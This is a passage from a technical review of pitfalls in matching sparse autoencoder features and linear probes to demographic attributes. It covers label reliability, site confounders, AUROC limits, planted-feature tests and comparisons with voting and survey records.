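Attenuation complicates comparisons between labels. If a second label has a reliability of 0.5 instead of 0.9, a feature with the same true correlation of 0.8 will have an observed correlation of only 0.47. An auditor who found 0.64 for sex and 0.47 for ethnicity might conclude that the model encodes sex more strongly, when the difference arises because the hospital records ethnicity less carefully.

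Wrong yes-or-no labels have a similar effect on the AUROC. With two groups of equal size and a share e of the labels in each wrong at random, the observed score is

0.5 + (1 − 2e) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

so 10% wrong labels turn a true 0.90 into 0.82.

Running these formulas backwards gives a corrected correlation, which is valid only if the errors in the feature and the label are unrelated to each other and to the true values. Shared errors, like those possible in the pathology study, already raise the correlation, and correcting for attenuation would inflate it further. It is safer to report the raw correlation first, then the corrected one with the reliabilities it depends on.

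### A feature that tracks the hospital

Suppose that a dataset contains 100 patients from each of two hospitals. In the first, 60% of the patients are Black, and in the second 20%. A feature responds to some peculiarity of the first hospital's images, such as a marker in the corner, and to nothing else. It is active for every patient there and for nobody at the second hospital. For two yes-or-no variables the Pearson correlation reduces to

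r = [P(active and Black) − P(active) P(Black)] / √[ P(active)(1 − P(active)) P(Black)(1 − P(Black)) ]

The numerator is 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10 and the denominator is √(0.25 × 0.24) = 0.245, so the correlation with race is 0.41. The AUROC is 0.71. Yet the feature carries no information about race beyond the hospital's name.

None of the safeguards against chance correlations will catch this. A correlation of 0.41 among 200 patients is well above 0.30, which the best of 3,072 noise features rarely exceeds. The correlation will also appear in a held-out half of the data from the same two hospitals, and a larger sample will only make it look more certain.

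Comparing patients within each hospital does catch this error. In the first hospital, the feature is active for Black and non-Black patients alike. Shuffling race only between patients of the same hospital fixes the permutation test in the same way. Each shuffle then leaves 60 Black patients in the first hospital and 20 in the second, so it gives 0.41 again, and the real result no longer looks unusual. Data from a third hospital would be another good test. All of these checks only work for differences that someone recorded, and hospitals may differ in scanners, referral patterns and patients' ages all at once.

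Yan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case of the same kind, in which a chest X-ray model attributes a pneumonia diagnosis to a unit labelled "lung opacity" that actually responds to hospital-specific markings. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) deliberately introduced a confounder by training a gender probe on sentences where gender was correlated with whether the sentence was about a profession or a personality trait. On balanced test sentences, the probe's AUROC was 0.62, compared with 0.70 for a probe trained without the correlation. The results for weaker correlations were too noisy to show a steady decline.

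### Texts that contain no evidence

A low score can be misleading too. Suppose a language model has a feature that is active whenever a text explicitly mentions that its author is Muslim, and never otherwise. A share m of the Muslim authors' texts contain such a mention, and none of the other authors' texts do. Draw one text from each group. With probability m, the feature is active on the Muslim author's text and ranks the pair correctly. Otherwise it is inactive on both, and the tie counts half, so

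AUROC = m + (1 − m)/2 = 0.5 + m/2

If one text in five mentions the author's religion, the feature's AUROC is 0.60, which is poor by the usual standards even though the feature makes no false identifications. The score mostly measures how often people mention their religion.

Hai and Li's theory concerns the same problem in linear probes. In their opening example, an auditor uses a probe to test whether a language model encodes gender. The probe's AUROC is 1.0 on pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", 0.70 on a realistic collection of texts where about seven sentences in ten mention no demographic attribute, and 0.55 on a sample of 100 sentences with even fewer mentions. The auditor could therefore draw different conclusions about the same model depending on which score they report.

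In the theory, a share α of the texts in both groups contain a demographic marker, such as "he" or "she". The activations of marked texts form two clusters, one per group, whose centres are s standard deviations apart. Unmarked texts lie halfway between them. The best possible AUROC is then

α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below z. The three terms correspond to pairs in which both texts are marked, one is, and neither is. When the clusters are far apart, both values of Φ are close to 1 and the formula simplifies to 1 − (1 − α)²/2. With α = 0.3 this is 0.755. The religion feature would score only 0.65 with m = 0.3, because there only one group's texts contain markers.

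Hai and Li tested the formula on six language models and four attributes: gender, race, religion and age. When every sentence contained a marker, all 24 combinations scored 1.000, even though the distance s ranged from about 8 to 40. Such a test shows that the model registers the word "she", but it can't be used to rank models. With markers in 30% of 300 sentences, scores fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, a little below the theoretical maximum. Hai and Li attribute the gap to the small amount of training data. More complicated probes did not generally help, and under the theory's assumptions no classifier can score higher than the formula predicts.

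The score of 0.55 needs a different treatment. If a probe is guessing, its AUROC on n₁ and n₂ held-out texts from the two groups has a standard deviation of

√[ (n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₂) ]

With 50 texts from each group, the standard deviation is 0.058, so a score has to reach about 0.60 to pass a 5% test. A score of 0.55 could easily come from a model that encodes no gender, or from one that separates "he" from "she" perfectly when only 5% of the sentences contain either word. In this situation, Hai and Li recommend reporting the audit as underpowered rather than the model as unbiased. By their formula, an auditor with 100 held-out sentences needs markers in roughly 16% of them for an 80% chance of detection, however strongly the model encodes the attribute. Cross-validation, which reuses the same texts for training and testing in turn, needs a wider margin, so they multiply the standard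 deviation by 1.4.

The theory's third cause of failure is that the activations may lie on a curved surface, where a linear probe can use only the straight-line distance between groups. Hai and Li confirmed this on artificial data but treat it as a rough explanation for real models.

The assumption that unmarked texts carry no information is more doubtful. Hai and Li used the gender probe to score sentences that described professions without mentioning gender. The scores separated stereotypically male occupations from stereotypically female ones with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.87, depending on the model. A probe can therefore score higher than the formula predicts by using stereotypes in real texts, where occupation and gender are correlated.

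### Matching totals instead of people

Sometimes a researcher has no individual records and can only compare averages. Suppose three districts have 100 residents each, and in each one a feature is active for exactly as many residents as belong to group B.

| District | Members of group B | Residents with the feature active | In both, if the two are unrelated within districts | In both, at the least |
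|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 20 | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Centre | 50 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| South | 80 | 80 | 64 | 60 |

Across districts, the correlation between the feature and group membership is 1. Across the 300 individuals, it is 0.24 if the two are unrelated within each district, and 1 if the feature is active for exactly the members of group B. If the two overlap as little as possible, it is −0.20, and members of group B are less likely than other residents to activate the feature. The district totals are the same in all three cases, so they don't determine the correlation across individuals.

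Adding more districts doesn't solve this. A match with a census table or survey average can support claims about districts or demographic groups, but claims about individuals require individual labels. This matters for audits because discrimination happens to individual applicants and patients, and a feature that matches regional statistics may encode nothing about them beyond their region.

### Features that miss cases

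The inputs that activate a feature can show that it activates correctly, but not how often it fails to activate when it should. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on texts similar to those that activate it.

To measure a feature's sensitivity, the researchers gave a language model 15 texts that activated the feature, asked for ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many of these activated it. They gave the model no description of the feature, so a bad description could not cause a low score. In an SAE with about a million features, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B, they found 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less.

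Tian and colleagues used human raters to check whether some generated texts failed to activate a feature because they were not similar enough to its real examples. The raters, who did not know where each text came from, judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, almost the same as the 83% for texts that did activate it.

One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption. If an SAE has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra, the mathematics feature can stay inactive on algebra texts because training rewards having few active features. Larger SAEs have more of these specific features, which may be why their sensitivity was lower. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. These averages exclude rare features and features that need a long context, which removed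 79% of the sample for the largest SAEs.

Low sensitivity adds to the problem of missing evidence. If 30% of Muslim authors' texts mention their religion and the feature is active on only 40% of those texts, it is active on 12% of the group's texts and its AUROC is 0.56. An auditor who assumed that the model had no information about religion in the other 88% would be badly wrong.

The opposite fault, being active on too many texts, is easy to miss with the AUROC. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 texts mention a rare religion, and a feature is active on all of them and on 100 others. Half its activations are wrong, but its AUROC is 0.995, because the 100 errors are only about 1% of the 9,900 texts that don't mention the religion. The Pearson correlation, 0.70, is a fairer summary. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) checked whether 18 such scores dropped after randomly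 deleting half of the correct labels or adding as many wrong ones. The Pearson correlation, F1 and three other scores passed both checks. The AUROC failed one of them, mainly because of rare labels, and which one it failed depended on whether the label or the feature was treated as the truth.

### What a validation report should state

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state their comparison with chance, their uncertainty and the scope of their claim. For a feature matched to a sensitive attribute, this means reporting at least the following:

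- how many features and labels the researcher searched, and whether the final score comes from data that played no part in the search
- the number of independent people, not only the number of patches or sentences
- where the labels came from, and how reliable they are
- the score with a confidence interval, and the score that shuffled labels or a random network would give
- the score within each hospital, district or other site
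- how many texts or images contain explicit evidence of the attribute
- how often the feature misses labelled cases, and how often it is active on others
- which other features match about as well
- whether the claim is about individuals or groups, and whether it goes beyond correlation

Most of this takes little compute, since the activations can be reused. The smallest possible p-value with B shuffles is 1/(B + 1), so even 20 shuffles can give a p-value below 0.05.

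A good summary might read: "We chose this feature from 3,072 using 100 patients. In 100 other patients from the same two hospitals, it correlates with self-reported race at 0.35 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.51), but within each hospital the correlation is about 0.04." Readers who saw only the overall correlation would think the feature represents race, but the near-zero correlation within each hospital makes it much more likely that the feature represents the hospital.

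## Experiments in which the correct features are known

Nobody has a list of a real network's features to check an interpretation against. Controlling false discoveries can rule out a chance match, and comparing patients within hospitals can expose one kind of confounder, but neither shows that the network has the feature someone attributes to it. Researchers therefore use settings where the features are known. They plant features in artificial data or choose a task whose mechanism others have already worked out, then run the usual matching procedure and count how often a good match is wrong.

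### Planted features that SAEs miss

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 features as random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each artificial activation was a weighted sum of about 20 of them. Korznikov and colleagues trained four types of SAE on these activations, each with the right number of features and the right number active at once. They counted a planted feature as recovered if some SAE feature pointed in nearly the same direction, as measured by cosine similarity:

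cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

This is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

When all the planted features were equally common, the TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of activations for each input, recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK SAE, which fixes only the average number, had a match above 0.8 for 3 of the 3,200 features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the other three types of SAE recovered 7% to 9%. All four reproduced about 71% of the variance in the activations, so good reconstruction did not indicate that an SAE had found the right features.

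Almost all the recovered features were among the most common, so an auditor looking for a small religious group should expect the model to represent the group but the SAE to have no feature for it.

### Matched features that do nothing

In July 2026, Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested whether SAE features that match a planted feature also affect the output. The network was tiny:

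h = Wx
x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The network compresses 32 inputs, x, into 8 activations, h, and is trained to reconstruct the inputs from them. Each input is a planted feature, which is zero 95% of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training penalised errors on some inputs more than on others, and the network represented the 22 most heavily penalised inputs well and dropped the other 10. Each feature's direction is a column of the weight matrix W, so the correct directions are known exactly.

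Bal trained SAEs with 128 features on h. A good one had 4 features active at a time, and a deliberately degraded one had 13. For each of the 22 planted features, Bal found the SAE feature with the largest absolute cosine similarity and counted the planted feature as recovered if the similarity reached 0.90. The ablation test used inputs that contained only the planted feature. Bal set the matched SAE feature to zero and compared the fall in the corresponding output with the average change in the other outputs. The steering test used inputs without the planted feature and forced the matched SAE feature on.

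Ablation had no effect for 17 of the 22 matched features in the degraded SAE and for 2 of 22 in the well-trained one. In these cases, the matched SAE feature was never active when the planted feature was present, so there was nothing to remove.

Bal's abstract describes all 17 as having passed the 0.90 bar, but the detailed results identify only one that did, at 0.92. Only about a tenth of the planted features passed the bar in that SAE, so most of the 17 were poor matches that nobody should have trusted. Bal later retrained everything with settings that make the computation exactly repeatable, and this run gives a fairer error rate for good matches.

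| | Well-trained SAE | Degraded SAE |
|---|---|---|
| First run: matches with no ablation effect | 2 of 22 | 17 of 22 |
| Second run: matches at 0.90 or better | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Second run: of those, never active | 2 (9%) | 3 (17%) |

The five failures in the second run had absolute cosines between 0.986 and 0.9998, so a stricter threshold would not have helped much. They occurred because a network short of space can store two features along one line, pointing in opposite directions. Planted features 1 and 8 were such a pair. The SAE had a feature pointing towards feature 1, and because Bal's matching ignored signs, this SAE feature counted as a match for both. It was active on every test input with feature 1 and on none with feature 8. Requiring a positive cosine would have excluded all five matches before any ablation.

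The steering test gave the opposite result for the same pairs. Pushing the SAE feature in the negative direction raised the output for feature 8 about 310 times as much as it changed the outputs for the other features. The finding of "no causal effect" therefore holds only for ablation. An auditor monitoring this SAE feature would never detect feature 8, but could still control feature 8 by steering the SAE feature.

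Bal also tried the method on a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, an early language model. This model has no planted features to match, so for each of 83 concepts Bal wrote 8 sentences with the concept and 8 without it, and used the difference in average activations as the concept's direction. Bal had to lower the threshold for a match to 0.5, and still only 7 concepts passed. One of the 7 matched features (14%, with a 95% interval from under 1% to 58%) was never active on its concept. The matching also looked doubtful, because a single SAE feature was the nearest match for 8 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

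### A reference dictionary made from labels

Makelov and colleagues chose a middle ground between toy models and open-ended text, a task whose mechanism earlier researchers had traced inside GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". The mechanism depends on three attributes: the recipient's name, the giver's name (which appears twice) and which of the two comes first.

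The researchers wrote the sentences from a template, so they knew all three attributes for each one. That was enough to build a reference dictionary by subtraction. The vector for Mary as recipient is the average activation over sentences where she is the recipient, minus the average over all sentences:

u(recipient = Mary) = E[a | recipient = Mary] − E[a]

If a unit averages 5 overall and 7 when Mary is the recipient, its entry in the vector is 2. The dictionary then approximates the activations for any sentence as

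a ≈ E[a] + u(recipient) + u(giver) + u(order)

The labelled vectors do well on the tests that Makelov and colleagues then applied to SAEs, so the vectors' performance is a standard for SAEs to meet.

The approximation test replaced the model's activations with each dictionary's reconstruction and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name survived. A companion test kept only the part of the activations that the reconstruction had missed, to see whether the preference disappeared. SAEs of the original design did well on both tests if they had been trained on sentences from the task, but SAEs trained on general web text did not.

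For the control test, Makelov and colleagues tried to change one attribute, such as the recipient, without disturbing the others. The reference dictionary does this by subtracting one vector and adding another. They allowed SAEs the same two changes and checked whether the model then predicted the same word as it did with activations from a sentence that contained the new name. They also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced, because an edit that replaced everything would succeed without separating the attributes. The original SAE design did much worse than the reference dictionary. Two newer designs, gated and TopK, were competitive with the reference dictionary when trained on the task, especially when the researchers chose the features that worked best rather than those whose labels fitted.

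For interpretability, they scored features by F1, which combines precision (the share of a feature's active cases that have the attribute) with recall (the share of cases with the attribute that activate it):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Many SAE features scored above 0.8 for some meaningful set of sentences, which guarantees that precision and recall are both at least 0.67.

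The failures are at least as useful to an auditor. In one part of the model, the activations encoded both the giver's and the recipient's names, and removing the information about either name changed the output by a similar amount. But in the best settings, SAEs had a feature with an F1 score of at least 0.5 for 81% to 85% of recipient names and only 5% to 10% of giver names. The vectors for recipient names were slightly longer, and when Makelov and colleagues shrank them, more giver features appeared. A search of these SAEs would have wrongly suggested that the model barely represented the giver's name there.

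The SAEs also tended to split the order of the names, which has only two possible values, into ten or more features. Each feature was active on a small group of sentences and had no clear meaning. If an SAE split sex in this way, ablating the best-matching feature would leave most of the information about sex in place.

The approach requires someone to choose the right attributes. Makelov and colleagues could rely on earlier work that had identified them, but a fairness auditor can't, because the law sets the attributes whether or not the model computes with them. In the loan network, the vector for group B would be the income direction, as with the probe for race.

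### SAE features against ordinary probes

If labels are available, an auditor could skip the SAE and train an ordinary probe. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on 113 yes-or-no tasks with known labels, such as judging whether a historical figure is male or whether a sentence is grammatical. The main experiments used the language model Gemma-2-9B.

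Kantamneni and colleagues built each SAE probe by fitting a logistic regression to the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between positive and negative training examples. The ordinary probes used the raw activations and included logistic regression, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. In most experiments, they chose the best method on validation data and then scored it on test data. They did this once with the ordinary probes alone and once with SAE probes added, so the difference in test scores measures what an analyst would gain by having SAEs.

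With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. This was not very surprising, because an SAE loses some of the information in the activations. The researchers expected SAEs to help when data was poor, because using a short list of meaningful features should make errors less likely.

| Condition | What they changed | Result |
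|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | no average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Label noise | up to half of the training labels flipped | logistic regression better on average |
| Covariate shift | test texts translated, reworded or otherwise altered, on 8 tasks | logistic regression better on average |

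The last two rows compare a single SAE probe with logistic regression, because validation data with wrong labels or from a different distribution can't be used to choose the best method reliably.

Some of the apparent successes of SAEs came from comparing them with weak baselines. SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of tasks when both used only the last token of the text. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use every token, but fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could too.

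One of the shifted tasks shows why a feature's high score may not hold on new data. A single feature identified sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64, and the feature was not active on the French phrase. A religion feature validated only on English applications could fail in the same way on applications written in Arabic.

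The best single feature for predicting whether a historical figure was male scored 0.89, but its automatically generated description was "references to female individuals". It did so by being inactive for men. An auditor who saw only the score might mistake it for a male feature and steer it in the wrong direction.

SAE features did help to find faults in the data. One feature appeared to detect ungrammatical sentences and often disagreed with the labels in a standard dataset. According to a majority vote of three language models, 25% of those labels were wrong, and on the mislabelled sentences the feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. Another feature, which seemed to separate human from AI writing, mostly responded to punctuation, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. Logistic regression could also expose both faults. Subhash and Josh, the study's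 two lead authors, report in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that existing SAE tools made the work considerably easier. They suspect that logistic regression would miss a spurious feature that was only the second or third most relevant.

Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the model's true features might give a probe little advantage. Artificial data can show how far SAEs fall short of those features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted 16,384 features, some correlated and some arranged in hierarchies, such as a breed of dog under "dog". The best SAE design detected planted features with an average F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression trained on the labels reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features. So ordinary probes are usually better for testing whether a model encodes a labelled attribute, and SAEs are more useful for finding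 variables nobody thought to label.

### Testing the scores

Planted features can also show whether the scores researchers use on real models are higher for SAEs that recover the true features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, built a perfect SAE from planted features and compared it with 35 trained ones. One of the scores, spurious correlation removal, seems well suited to fairness work. On a real model, the test starts with a classifier trained on biased examples, such as a set in which all the doctors are men. It then ablates the SAE features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

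In Chanin's artificial version, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When the test ablated 500 features instead of the usual 10, better SAEs tended to score worse, with a rank correlation of −0.64. Sparse probing, which measures how well a few SAE features predict a label, was more reliable. On tasks the SAE could be expected to handle, probing scores had a rank correlation of between 0.48 and 0.87 with how closely the SAE's directions matched the planted ones.

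Korznikov and colleagues ran the opposite check on real language models, using SAEs with parts held at or near random values. These did nearly as well as fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). In one version, though, each direction only had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which still allows a cosine of 0.6 with a meaningful direction perpendicular to that starting point. When Makelov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, their control test gave much worse results than with a trained SAE. A test built around one well-understood task may therefore detect a failure that general benchmarks miss.

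### Why toy error rates do not transfer

The toy experiments prove that a nearly perfect match can fail, but their percentages cannot serve as error rates for a deployed system, since they vary widely even between toy models. Korznikov and colleagues got either 99.9% or 43% recovery from the same SAE design, depending on how common the features were. In Bal's degraded SAE, the share of features that met the threshold rose from about a tenth to 18 of 22 after a change in computing settings.

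It isn't clear whether results from toy models should be adjusted up or down when applied to real models. Toy models are easier because they are built so that every feature is a straight direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they are correlated, so the artificial data can't be set to match. But Bal's model may be harder in one respect. It has only 8 dimensions for 22 features, so features often point in exactly opposite directions. Such pairs may be rarer in a model with thousands of dimensions, which has far more room for nearly perpendicular directions.

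The share of accepted matches that are wrong also depends on how many of the candidates are correct. Suppose a matching test accepts 90% of correct candidates and 5% of incorrect ones. About 5% of the accepted matches are wrong if half the candidates are correct, but about 51% are wrong if only one in twenty is. A toy model in which every planted feature has a good counterpart resembles the first case, and a search through thousands of SAE features for one that represents race may resemble the second.

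An auditor therefore has to measure the error on the deployed model. Bal's least demanding check, which counts how often the feature is active on cases known to have the attribute, would have exposed every failed match in the second run. Bal recommends repeating the validation whenever the SAE is retrained, and using an SAE only with the exact version of the model it was validated on.

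## Model representations compared with survey and demographic records

Researchers who look for social features in a language model often write or choose the test sentences themselves. In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained a small model on Jane Austen's novels and used 318 hand-picked sentences to link its SAE features to gender, class and other themes. Such sentences can show what a feature responds to, but not whether the model's representation of a social group matches the group's actual members. Researchers can test that against voting records, surveys and population registers, because other people collected them for other purposes.

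### Political ideology and lawmakers' votes

*Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) compares model activations with voting records. Political scientists use each American lawmaker's votes to calculate a score called DW-NOMINATE, which runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Kim and colleagues prompted three open language models to produce a statement by each of 552 politicians and recorded the activations of the models' attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Llama-2-7b-chat has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. For each head, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict the politician's score from the head's activations.

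The researchers measured success with Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on how the scores are ordered. On politicians left out of the probes' training, the best head in each model reached about 0.85, compared with about 0.15 when the scores were shuffled. The models could have memorised the scores, which were probably in their training data, so the researchers applied the same probes, without retraining, to prompts that named 400 news outlets. The predictions correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with ratings of the outlets' slant by politically balanced panels.

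The probes may still detect party more than ideology. If a legislature has two equally large parties whose ideology scores don't overlap, a probe that recognises only party will have a rank correlation of √3/2, or about 0.87, with those scores. Recent Congresses nearly fit this description. Correlations within each party would show whether the probes detect anything beyond party, just as comparisons within each hospital did for race. Hu, Yang and colleagues also warn, in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, that placing political opinions on a single axis can confound different concepts.

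Kim, Evans and Schein also used the probes' directions to steer the models' essays on nine policy issues. Another language model, whose ratings had already closely matched those of ten people, rated the essays' slant. Steering strength correlated with slant at 0.38 to 0.61, so these directions can affect what the models write.

### Comparing distances between groups

A voting score places each person on a single scale, but a survey covers hundreds of questions, and no single activation has to correspond to any of them. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) therefore uses representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that compares distances. It tests whether groups that give similar answers also have representations that are close together in the model.

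Robbani took survey answers from the American Trends Panel of the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and defined 169 groups by pairs of attributes, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. The survey distance between groups i and j is

D_survey(i, j) = average over shared questions q of W(pᵢ, pⱼ)

where pᵢ is the distribution of group i's answers to q. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average number of steps along the answer scale that would turn one group's answers into the other's. The model distance is

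D_model(i, j) = 1 − cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)

where aᵢ is the list of activations at the end of a prompt such as "This survey respondent's race is Asian and their religion is Hindu." Robbani used four wordings of each prompt and averaged their activations.

Suppose that three groups answer one question, and that the model has only two activations.

| Group | Agree | Unsure | Disagree | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
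| Young Democrats | 60% | 30% | 10% | (1, 0) |
| Older Democrats | 50% | 30% | 20% | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Older Republicans | 10% | 30% | 60% | (0.6, 0.8) |

For a single question, W is the sum of the gaps between cumulative shares. Among young Democrats, 60% agree and 90% agree or are unsure. Among older Democrats, the figures are 50% and 80%, so W is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The cosine between the model's activations for the two groups is 0.8, so the model distance, 1 − 0.8, is also 0.2. The same calculations apply to the other pairs.

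| Pair of groups | Survey distance | Rank | Model distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young and older Democrats | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 2 |
| Older Democrats and older Republicans | 0.8 | 2 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Young Democrats and older Republicans | 1.0 | 3 | 0.40 | 3 |

With m distances and a difference d between the two ranks of each pair, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [m(m² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 2)/(3 × 8) = 0.5

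The score is mediocre because the activations place the two older groups almost together, although their opinions differ widely. Activations that separated the parties and ignored age would score 0.87, so a high correlation doesn't show that the model represents both attributes. It also doesn't show that the model links each group to the right answers, because the survey distances would stay the same if every group's answers were reversed, with Democrats disagreeing and Republicans agreeing.

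Three groups are also too few for a test, because randomly assigned labels would match perfectly one time in six. Robbani had 18 to 33 groups for each pair of attributes, which gave 153 to 528 distances between groups.

### How well the distances match

Robbani calculated the correlation at 1,089 locations in Mistral-7B, a small open language model. These included all 1,024 attention heads and 33 points in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows the best head's correlation after two corrections for choosing it from so many candidates. For the first, Robbani chose the head using three prompt wordings and scored it on the fourth. The second used half of the groups to choose the head and the rest to score it. The last two columns describe a single head, number 16 in layer 11, which did well for every pair of attributes.

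| Attributes | Best head, corrected | Head 16: share of noise ceiling | Head 16: correlation after removing word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.59–0.63 | 74% | 0.59 |
| Education and income | 0.58–0.63 | 70% | 0.35 |
| Religion and party | 0.50–0.52 | 68% | 0.59 |
| Race and party | 0.41–0.52 | 69% | 0.58 |
| Race and ideology | 0.30–0.41 | 53% | 0.37 |
| Race and religion | 0.21–0.32 | 39% | 0.23 |

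The attenuation formula gives the noise ceiling, which is the highest correlation possible given the reliability of the two sets of distances. The reliability of the survey distances was about 0.99, estimated from simulated repeat surveys. The reliability of the model distances was 0.72 to 0.94, estimated from agreement between different prompt wordings. The ceiling was therefore between 0.84 and 0.96, so noise explains little of the gap between the model and the survey.

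The last column deals with a more mundane explanation. "$30,000 to $50,000" resembles "$50,000 to $75,000" as a string of words, and people in neighbouring income bands also tend to have similar opinions. Robbani measured the similarity of the group descriptions with a small text-comparison model and found that this alone correlated with the survey distances at 0.21 to 0.64. A partial correlation removes the part that word similarity accounts for:

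ρ(M, S | T) = [ρ(M, S) − ρ(M, T) ρ(S, T)] / √[(1 − ρ(M, T)²)(1 − ρ(S, T)²)]

For education and income, the correlation between model and survey distances at head 16 fell from 0.67 to 0.35 after controlling for text distances, so about half of the match may come from ordered words. For race and religion, the remaining correlation of 0.23 was not statistically significant (p = 0.056). A better text-comparison model might reduce both correlations further.

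Results for the pairs that included race also depended on the wording of the prompt. The best head for race and religion scored 0.45 with one prompt and 0.16 with another. When Robbani repeated the analysis on three versions of a second model, Qwen3-8B, the other five attribute pairs again passed the correction for selection, but the race and religion pair failed in all three. A good result for party or income therefore doesn't justify expecting one for race.

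### Whether the model's answers depend on the group

Robbani then placed a survey question after the description of the group and read the model's predicted answers from the probabilities of the answer letters. Replacing the whole identity, for example changing a young Democrat to an older Republican, brought the prediction only about 0.004 closer to the new group's real answers. That is under 2% of the average prediction error, which was about 0.37. The figure was 3.2% in a second estimate based on different questions, and 3.9% for an instruction-tuned version of the model.

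These percentages need to be read with some care, because even a perfect model should barely change its answers when two groups agree. It would be better to compare the model's changes with the gap between the groups' real answers. In the one example Robbani gives, people aged 18 to 29 and people aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 percentage points on a question, while the model's predictions for them differed by 1.7 points.

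Robbani looked for the pathway from identity to answer using activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. At the token that gave the group's identity, the patch replaced the output of all 32 heads in one layer with the output recorded for a different group. Robbani repeated this at every layer for each of the six attribute pairs, using 12 pairs of groups and 20 questions per pair. Questions put to the same two groups are not independent, so the significance test used only the average for each of the 12 pairs of groups. If patching had no effect, each average would be as likely to be negative as positive, so the test compared the real result with all 4,096 possible combinations of signs.

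None of the 32 layers passed the test after correction for multiple comparisons. Robbani had picked layer 11 before the sweep because of head 16, but its effect was significant only for race and ideology (p = 0.002), one of the attribute pairs that matched the survey least well. Age and party, the best match by one of the two corrections, gave p = 0.022 at layer 11, which was not significant after correction for the 12 tests of this kind. Education and income, the other main candidate for best match, gave p = 0.23.

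So a model's answers may not depend on how it arranges groups, even when that arrangement matches the survey. The result for race and ideology is good evidence that identity can matter where the match is weak. The negative results are less convincing, because twelve averages can easily miss a moderate effect and a patch to one layer can miss information that other layers also carry. Robbani also measured the match with the survey on prompts without a question. Adding a question lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.10 for education and income, and from 0.67 to 0.39 for age and party. Some of the structure that Robbani found may therefore be gone by the time the model answers. The causal experiments cover only Mistral-7B, and only answers read from letter probabilities.

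Steering a validated feature may move a model's predictions in the wrong direction. For race and religion, patching head 16 alone left the predictions farther from the target group's real answers than patching a random head did, in all 12 pairs. Scrambling the order of the copied activations changed the output about twice as much but in no consistent direction, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain the harm.

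Earlier work suggested a closer link between representations and answers. In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang trained probes to predict how 22 demographic groups answer survey questions. The probes' predictions were 52% to 66% better aligned with the groups' real answers than the models' own outputs were. Changing SAE features for particular groups also moved the models' outputs towards or away from those groups' answers.

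Robbani found a smaller advantage of the same kind: a probe on head 16 was 21% to 31% closer to the survey than the model's answers were. But averaging other groups' real answers to the question gave an even closer estimate, without using any information about the group itself. For age and party, the average error of this baseline was 0.133, compared with 0.211 for a probe. The probe on head 16 was also almost useless for ranking the groups on a given question, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.07, although survey noise would allow correlations above 0.8. Most of its advantage therefore came from predicting how people in general answer each question. Applying the same baseline would show how much of the 52% to 66% improvement comes from predicting differences between groups.

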